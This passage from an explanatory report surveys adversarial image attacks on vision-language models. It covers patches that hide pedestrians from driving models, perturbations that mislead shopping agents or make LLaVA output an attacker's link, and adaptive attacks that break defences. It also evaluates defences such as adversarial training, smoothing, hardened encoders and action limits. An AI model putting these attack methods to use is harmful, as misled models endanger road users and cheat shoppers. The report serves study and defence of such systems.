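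The patches often removed the pedestrian from the model's description. Dolphins' descriptions included the pedestrian in 92.3% of ordinary frames and 21.2% of attacked ones. LeapVAD's descriptions included the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames, but its output contained the unsafe advice in 68.4%. These two percentages add up to 116.6%, so in at least 16.6% of attacked frames, LeapVAD's output included both the pedestrian and the unsafe advice.

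In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested each adversarial patch on the models it was not made for. The patches kept 73 to 91% of their success, and transferred better between the two models whose encoders the researchers class as CLIP-based. They transferred far better than jailbreak images do between open models, perhaps because a patch that hides a pedestrian changes what the model recognises. The experiment covered only three models and two scenes, so it is weak evidence about driving models in general.

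Driving systems can be vulnerable to adversarial images even without a language model. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested adversarial patches on route planners that don't use one. With the planner DiffusionDrive, the patches raised the share of cases in which the car came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. They never made a planner leave the road or drive the wrong way, so they did not give complete control of the car.

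An attacker who can alter the video itself has more freedom. Bin Jahlan, Alhothali and Alhothali (2026), in *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models*, used surrogate models to compute changes to driving videos, then tested the altered videos on three other models without having any of them drive. On one collection of videos, the attack succeeded in 84.2% of cases on Qwen2.5-VL and 46.2% on Dolphins, which was built for driving. They measured success by how few words a model's description of the altered video shared with its description of the original, so a harmless rewording could count as a success.

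Two older studies used real vehicles. In *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), two small robots completed 72.22% of their runs without an attack and 11.11% of those with adversarial patches along the route. One robot drove past a stop sign and the other hit a vehicle carrying a patch. In *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a full test vehicle left its route in seven of ten attacked runs and in none of the clean ones. With only ten runs, the true rate under attack could be from about 35% to 93%.

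The attack on the test vehicle fed the noise directly into the model's input. Someone with access to that input could also replace the video altogether. The test shows how the model responds to an adversarial image, but doesn't establish that an object beside the road could produce one. NVIDIA's patch fooled a model about a traffic light only when it was in exactly the right place, which shows how much less effective an attack can be on a street than in a digital file. Fernandez and colleagues designed their patches to tolerate small changes, including shifts of 5 pixels and brightness changes of 10%, but did not print them. They say the next step is to test with physical displays on a closed course.

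Attacks are easier on a screen than on a road. NVIDIA gives the example of a banner advertisement that a computer-use agent captures in a screenshot. The advertiser doesn't have to deal with printing, weather or camera noise, although the browser may resize or move the picture. Aichberger's first patches failed because they fitted one arrangement too closely, much as NVIDIA's did. More computing overcame that problem on the screen, but there is less evidence that it would on a road.

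### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that research on adversarial examples had drifted away from what attackers do. The group included researchers from universities, Meta and the security company Norton. They said attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. Their evidence includes the 100 evasive phishing pages mentioned earlier and a 2021 anti-phishing evasion contest.

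*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports only that its researchers could not identify an attacker who computed gradients to mislead a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that detects network intruders. An intruder doesn't have the detector's weights and usually can't query it, and many features of network traffic can't change independently. Making simple changes without feedback is more practical.

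Spam has the longest record of evasion for profit, and early spammers got past filters without using gradients. Evidence of evasion in other systems comes more often from researchers. Sharif's laboratory attack on face recognition with printed glasses and the evasion of PDF malware detectors described earlier were both experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposedly real-world cases, mostly from a list kept by the security organisation MITRE. In some of them, academics had attacked production systems without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

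But an attacker can optimise an image without computing a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who tries random changes and keeps the best one. Fernandez also made the roadside patches with a search that used only queries. Of the 65 studies of multimodal models that Jain and colleagues tabulate, 36 assume an attacker with no inside knowledge and 16 assume one with full access.

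How much an attacker gains from optimising an image depends on how well simpler methods work. Against GPT-4o, Wu and colleagues succeeded in 40% of tasks by adding written instructions to a listing, compared with 31% for the attack on the captioner, so an attacker who can add text has little reason to compute a perturbation. In Qian and Kang's test, writing "Best Deal" on the product picture worked in 19% of cases on GPT-4o, less than half as often as the computed perturbation. A seller might also prefer a change that shoppers and the website's staff won't notice. Apruzzese and colleagues wrote before shopping agents were common, so their evidence is of little help in predicting how sellers will respond to that incentive.

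### Would anyone notice?

It is hard to estimate from the 100 phishing pages how common computed attacks are, because the sample included only pages that the detector had been uncertain about. An optimised attack can push a score well past the decision boundary, as Biggio and colleagues did with malware, and a page that passed with high confidence would not be in the sample. Even if the 100 pages had been drawn at random from all evasive pages, finding no computed attacks among them would be compatible with a true share of up to about 3%.

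Attacks on agents may be even harder to find, because a successful one can leave an ordinary record. For example, the record may show that the user asked for a coffee machine and the agent bought one. The user may never learn that the agent passed over a better offer. A developer who investigates may blame the model's unreliability, since agents also choose badly without an attack. A low count of known incidents is therefore weak evidence that such attacks are rare, unless someone has been looking for them.

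An investigator would need the exact image the model received, at full quality, to tell an attack from an ordinary mistake. They could compare it with the seller's original photograph, or run the agent again with a clean picture of the same product. If removing only the faint pattern repeatedly changes the agent's choice, the pattern probably caused the original choice. A log of only the agent's clicks and written explanations isn't enough for this test.

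## Which defences work, and do they carry over to multimodal models?

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs, is the best-tested defence against small perturbations, and it carries over in part to vision-language models. The leading classifiers trained this way still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images and more than a third of attacked ImageNet images. They also make more mistakes on ordinary images than conventionally trained classifiers. Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee, but only against very small changes. Many other defences did well in their inventors' tests but failed against attacks designed for them.

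### Training on attacked images

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss low. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low even after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write the problem as

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ],

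where θ stands for the weights and E for the average over images x with labels y. The maximum covers every perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε.

For each batch of training images, the developer holds the weights fixed and alters the images with a few steps of projected gradient descent to raise the loss. The developer then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the correct labels. Each batch needs a new attack because updating the weights changes the model's weak points.

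The invented cat-and-dog classifier from the discussion of non-robust features shows how adversarial training can reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Together, the visible feature A and the faint but more reliable feature B identify about 99.6% of unaltered animals. If an attacker may change each feature by 0.1, accuracy falls to about 2%. Adversarial training would give B no weight, which would raise accuracy under attack to about 82% but lower it to 84% without an attack.

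The other drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the usual ten-step attack makes each round of training take nine times as much computation. Robust classifiers also benefit from larger networks and far more data. Their best CIFAR-10 model learned from 300 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set.

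### How robust are the best classifiers?

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes white-box and black-box methods. The table combines an early copy of the leaderboard with the leading scores that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports. Budgets are in grey levels.

| Classifier | Images | Budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked |
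|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Leader in late 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Leader in July 2026 | CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Leader in July 2026 | ImageNet | 4 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so progress there has slowed or moved elsewhere. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that reached 71% accuracy on ImageNet at the same budget and 83.9% on clean images. It had about a billion parameters and was trained on about five billion examples.

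Both 2026 leaders are adversarially trained networks with *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) added. For each channel, the method measures the average value and typical spread over the training images. It then replaces values close to the average with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This raised robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.56% to 62.12% on ImageNet, with almost no change in clean accuracy.

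Bunzel mainly studies the loss of clean accuracy, which papers on defences rarely report against an undefended model. Robust models scored on average 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary versions of the same or a similar network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the average gap was 17.5 points. The ImageNet figure is the most reliable because Bunzel found an ordinary version of the same network for all 30 robust models there, but had to use a related network for many of the others.

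More computing power alone seems unlikely to solve the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers of many sizes on synthetic data of varying amount and quality, and fitted curves to the results. The curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. They imply that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. The group's best model took a little over 10²¹, so the forecast extrapolates to about a billion times more computation than they used for any model. It also assumes that the training method stays the same.

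People may not do better than 90% either. From a small test with images that had fooled their best network, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their original label. A 32-by-32-pixel picture contains so little detail that a change of 8 grey levels can make a horse look like something else. A classifier that scored 100% would therefore give some pictures a label that people reject.

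A classifier with high robust accuracy doesn't necessarily judge pictures as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used to make the pictures agreed with people about half the time. Their average had to be one half, because exactly one of the two classifiers must agree with the person each time. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers not used to make the pictures. These agreed with a participant's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time.

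Adversarial training also protects mainly against the changes used in training. Zaremba and colleagues point out that the developer has to know in advance what kinds of change an attacker may make. Training a classifier against shifts of 8 grey levels includes no examples of conspicuous stickers, overturned buses or misleading handwritten labels.

### A guarantee from random noise

Randomised smoothing makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts slightly, so the share of copies given each label can change only a little. The guarantees for text filters described earlier rest on the same principle, with randomly replaced tokens instead of noisy pixels. For images the noise usually follows a normal distribution, and Cohen and colleagues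 published the guarantee for that case in 2019.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label. The worst case for the defender is a classifier whose decision boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the attacker's perturbation, with a share p of the copies on the correct side. The distance from the image to that boundary is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

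where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a share p of a normal distribution falls. If the perturbation is shorter than R, more than half of the copies stay on the correct side and the label still wins. For noise of 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a label that wins at least 99% of the copies,

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16.

No change with a Euclidean size below 1.16 can alter the answer, whatever search the attacker uses. A change of size 1, for example, would leave the image at least 0.16 from the boundary, or about a third of a standard deviation, so the classifier would still assign the label to at least 63% of the copies.

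The software can only estimate p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. If 1,000 copies all receive the same label, p is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and R is 1.23. With 100,000 copies, all given the same label, R rises only to about 1.9.

This is a small distance for a large image. In a picture with 150,528 values, raising every value by one grey level gives a change of

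√150,528 × 1/255 ≈ 1.52,

which already exceeds 1.16. So does turning a single black pixel white, which has a size of √3 ≈ 1.73. The ImageNet budget of 4 grey levels allows changes of up to about 6.1, and the 16 grey levels common in attacks on closed models allow up to 24.3. The guarantee means more for a small picture. On a CIFAR-10 image, a Euclidean size of 1.16 is equivalent to shifting all 3,072 values by about 5 grey levels.

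Stronger noise would increase R if the classifier could still recognise the picture, but noise of 0.5 is already about 128 grey levels. Developers therefore train the classifier on noisy images. Zaremba and colleagues mention another approach, in which a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) cleans each copy before classification. An attack larger than R may still fail, because R is calculated for a worst case that real classifiers rarely match.

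Smoothing carries over most easily to a vision-language model that chooses from a short list of answers. Free descriptions of the same picture vary in wording, so the software would have to group those that mean the same thing before it could find the most common description. Smoothing would also require running a model with billions of parameters hundreds or thousands of times for each picture.

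### Defences that only hide the gradient

A defence can stop an attack from finding adversarial examples without removing any of them. For example, rounding every pixel value makes the gradient zero, as quantisation does in the image tokenizers described earlier. An attacker can often get past this defence by leaving out the rounding when computing the gradient.

Researchers call this gradient masking. Defensive distillation, which Carlini and Wagner broke, was an early case. According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine papers on defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking. The late-2020 copy of RobustBench lists four published defences that classified 89 to 94% of clean images correctly but kept at most 1.35% accuracy under AutoAttack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports strong masking even in models that have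 no obvious obstacle such as rounding and allow gradients to be computed at every step.

"Ensemble everything everywhere", a 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, shows how an attacker gets past the problem. The defence makes noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of one network using a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's other scores, then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers, and uses the third-highest remaining score for each category. The gradient therefore depends on only a few scores at a time and can change abruptly when their order changes.

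The defence had withstood AutoAttack. Attacks on it also produced patterns that looked like the target category, which many people take as a sign of real robustness. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) designed attacks specifically for this defence. They replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed the perturbation on that easier model, and tested it on the real one. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws of the noise, as in expectation over transformation. The table shows the accuracy that remained after each addition to the attack, which could change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels.

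| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two adapted attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The tests used 100 images from each collection, so differences of a few points mean little, but the fall from 61.8% to 10.9% is far too large to be chance. Fort found that the attack in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large. The figures above come from the corrected version.

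A simpler check would have revealed the problem earlier. Zhang and colleagues retrained the network's last layer so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the code from the original evaluation, which found one for only 60% of images. Carlini and colleagues had tested text attacks similarly, on cases they already knew had a solution.

These results are also a reason for caution about the leaderboard, because AutoAttack does not adapt to each defence. A value that MeanSparse has replaced with its average no longer responds to small changes, so its gradient is zero. Some of the 1.6 points that MeanSparse adds on CIFAR-10 and the 2.6 points it adds on ImageNet could therefore come from making adversarial examples harder to find, not from making the classifier more robust. This concern does not apply to the 73.71% and 59.56% that the same networks scored without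 MeanSparse.

Randomness can mislead testers of text defences as well. Chen and colleagues used the token search described earlier to attack three open chat models protected by different defences. With four fixed defences, including a filter for unnatural text and a reminder to behave safely, the models refused at most 2% of harmful requests. With three defences that randomly altered the prompt, they refused 62 to 88%. Chen and colleagues doubt that the random defences are so much better, because the attacker could add 20 tokens, enough to change the meaning of a request. They think the randomness disrupted the search.

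### Hardening the image encoder

Many vision-language models reuse a public image encoder, so a more robust encoder can protect several models at once. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained a copy of CLIP to keep its embeddings steady under attack. For the original encoder E₀ and the new one E, they chose E to minimise the average over training images of

max over δ of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖².

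The attack in the formula pushes the embedding away from its proper value, as in the encoder-only attacks described earlier, and the training pulls it back. The new encoder gives nearly the same embeddings as the old one on clean pictures, so a developer can swap it in without retraining the projector or the language model. The method needs no labels, and training took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

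Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder in the vision-language model LLaVA-1.5. The table shows the average score on two captioning tests and two sets of questions about images. This average is not a percentage, because caption scores can exceed 100.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Clean images | Changes up to 2 grey levels | Changes up to 4 grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
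| Hardened with a budget of 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| Hardened with a budget of 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

The test was demanding because the attacker had full access to the model and combined several searches, some of which aimed for a particular wrong answer. The encoder also has no rounding or added randomness to hide the gradient. The hardened model still lost about half of its clean score under changes of 2 grey levels. It did better against targeted attacks. In one example, changes of up to 4 grey levels made the original LLaVA answer with a web link chosen by the attacker, while the version whose encoder was hardened against changes of that size still described a busy street.

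In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP-style encoder from scratch on attacked images at web scale instead of repairing a finished one. They used adversarial training again when teaching the complete model to follow instructions. Compared with earlier defences, they report improvements of about 30% on captioning and 20% on questions about images.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compares the resulting model, Δ²LLaVA, with the others on the same four kinds of test. With changes of up to 4 grey levels, the average score was 1.0 for the ordinary LLaVA, 20.1 for the version with Schlarmann's encoder, and 61.5 for Δ²LLaVA. Δ²LLaVA was less accurate than the ordinary model on clean images. On 200 clean photographs, with 30 possible answers for each, it got 62.0% right, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary model. The version with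 Schlarmann's encoder scored about the same as Δ²LLaVA on these photographs, 61.5%, although its training took far less compute.

McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks with larger budgets, trying to make each model name the wrong shape, colour or texture for an object. They used four images and at most 100 steps of projected gradient descent. With changes of up to 16 grey levels, the attack needed 5.7 steps on average against the ordinary model and 18.8 against the one with Schlarmann's encoder. It never succeeded against Δ²LLaVA. With changes of up to 64 grey levels, a quarter of the brightness range, it succeeded against Δ²LLaVA after about 25 steps.

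The images from the successful attacks also differ between the two models. When the target answer was "cube", faint noise over a football was enough to fool the ordinary model, but the attack on Δ²LLaVA had to turn the ball into something with visible corners. A person would probably notice that change, so the attack is much harder to hide. However, the experiment was small, and its attacks ran for only 100 steps, while those on desktop agents took thousands.

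These results partly answer the question about closed models, where attackers commonly use 16 grey levels. A developer could harden a commercial model's encoder in the same way, but it would perform somewhat worse on ordinary pictures unless the developer found a way to recover the loss. Hardened encoders also share weaknesses, as the earlier transfer tests on LLaVA showed. If many developers adopt the same encoder, an attacker can again prepare images on a public copy.

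### Checking the picture against text

Software can also compare a model's description of a picture with text from another source. If a shop's listing describes a kettle and the model identifies a coffee machine, the software can stop the purchase. If no such text exists, a second model can describe the picture independently, and the software can compare the two descriptions. This check doesn't change the original model, so the model's clean accuracy stays the same, but it will sometimes block a correct answer because two accurate descriptions differ.

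Suppose an attack misleads the main model in 60% of cases and the check misses a fifth of those. The overall success rate falls to 12%, but only against an attacker who ignores the check. An adaptive attacker adds it to the search:

choose δ to minimise L_model(x + δ) + λ · L_check(x + δ),

where λ sets how much weight the search gives to passing the check. A trial that reuses images made for the undefended model doesn't measure how well the defence withstands this.

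The check helps most when it gets its information independently. Two models that share an encoder receive the same faulty embeddings and may produce the same wrong description. In the shopping-agent tests, giving a second model the same altered caption made the attack more successful. The attacker can also control the text, since a seller often writes the listing as well as supplying the picture. Jain and colleagues describe attacks that alter one kind of input to change how a model interprets the other.

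### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models are usually more accurate when they spend more computation on a question before answering. Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI found that, with text, the extra computation often makes them harder to attack too. As the models reasoned for longer, the success rate of many attacks on arithmetic problems and simple rules fell close to zero, even though the models had received no adversarial training for these tasks.

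The effect was much weaker for images. The researchers showed altered photographs to a version of OpenAI's o1 that accepts pictures and asked it to name the category. McDonald and colleagues reported that 46% of its answers were wrong at first and 39% with the most reasoning. These figures include any pictures the model would have misread without an attack. Longer reasoning also improved its answers on unaltered pictures, so in this test the defence took more computing time but did not reduce accuracy.

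Zaremba and colleagues reused images that other researchers had computed in 2023 to mislead Google's Bard, with changes of up to 16 grey levels. Because the images were not adapted to o1, the 39% is weak evidence of what an attacker could achieve with images made for that model. The later attack on o3, another OpenAI reasoning model, almost always succeeded.

The same study also ran a stronger test of a related attack, in which the attacker inserted embeddings instead of words and optimised them with full access to the model. This is closer to what an image lets an attacker do. More reasoning helped the model resist in nearly all the tasks, but a handful of embeddings succeeded almost every time when their size was unrestricted. The optimisation made some of them more than a thousand times as large as ordinary embeddings. When the researchers limited their size, reasoning helped more, but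 the attack still worked well with enough embeddings.

McDonald and colleagues suggest that reasoning fails on attacked images because the model starts from a corrupted view of the picture. They therefore expected reasoning to help more once the encoder had been hardened, and tested this on the same 200 altered photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

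| Model | Clean, no reasoning | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, no reasoning | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 38.0 | 44.5 |
| With Schlarmann's encoder | 61.5 | 71.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Δ²LLaVA | 62.0 | 72.5 | 62.0 | 73.0 |

On attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for the ordinary model and 9.5 and 11 points for the hardened ones. With 200 pictures, the differences between these gains are too small to be strong evidence by themselves. Two much larger models without hardening gained less. Qwen-2.5-VL-72B rose from 13.0% to 18.0% and Llama-3.2-Vision-90B from 27.0% to 27.5%, though they had to choose among 1,000 answers instead of 30.

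White-box attacks gave a clearer result. To imitate extra reasoning, McDonald and colleagues repeated a true statement about the picture five times in the prompt and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. With changes of up to 64 grey levels, this raised the average number of steps needed to mislead Δ²LLaVA from 25.4 to 63.2, but only from 6.2 to 7.4 for the ordinary model. The extra steps slow an attack but don't prevent it, and a real user can't usually supply the correct answer in the prompt.

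They also hardened the encoder of InternVL 3.5, an open model trained to reason at length, and found that thousands of tokens of reasoning then improved its answers significantly, but helped little without hardening. For one picture of a weevil, the hardened model's reasoning mentioned the insect's distinctive snout 28 times. The original model's reasoning mentioned it four times and concluded that it was absent, and the model's answer was wrong.

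*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that open reasoning models also became more robust when they reasoned for longer, but that the effect reversed if an attacker could read the intermediate steps. One reason to expect this is that a longer text has more places for something harmful to appear. If each step had a one in 1,000 chance of revealing forbidden information, the chance of revealing some would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

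### Limiting what a wrong answer can do

None of these defences makes a model reliable enough to trust with every action, so the system around it has to limit the damage. The simplest way is to accept only outputs on a fixed list. In NVIDIA's traffic-light example, software that accepts only "stop" and "go" would reject the answer "eject", but it would not catch "go" at a red light. Because a permitted output can still be wrong, the system also has to limit what that output can do. A shopping agent might be allowed to fill a basket but not pay, or to pay only up to an amount that ordinary software enforces.

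Independent sensors protect against errors that a list can't catch. Suppose an attacker can hide an obstacle from a car's camera 30% of the time and from its radar 5% of the time, and the two failures are unrelated. If the car brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it misses the obstacle 0.30 × 0.05 = 1.5% of the time. The same rule makes false alarms easier to cause. If the attacker can make each sensor detect a nonexistent obstacle with the same probabilities, the car brakes for no reason 1 − 0.70 × 0.95 = 33.5% of the time. A designer has to weigh missed obstacles against false alarms. Both calculations assume that the sensors fail independently, so they don't hold if a single model interprets both signals.

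Human confirmation works best for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as sending data or spending money. People stop reading requests that appear too often. A request for approval could have exposed the attack that emailed a user's calendar data to a stranger. Confirmation is weaker when the action looks normal, as when a shopping agent picks the right kind of product but passes over a better offer. Showing the person the original page and the alternatives helps, because a summary by the misled model may repeat its mistake.

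Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their outputs by exploiting weaknesses. It explicitly requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, but it sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these rules to most high-risk systems from August 2026 and to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.
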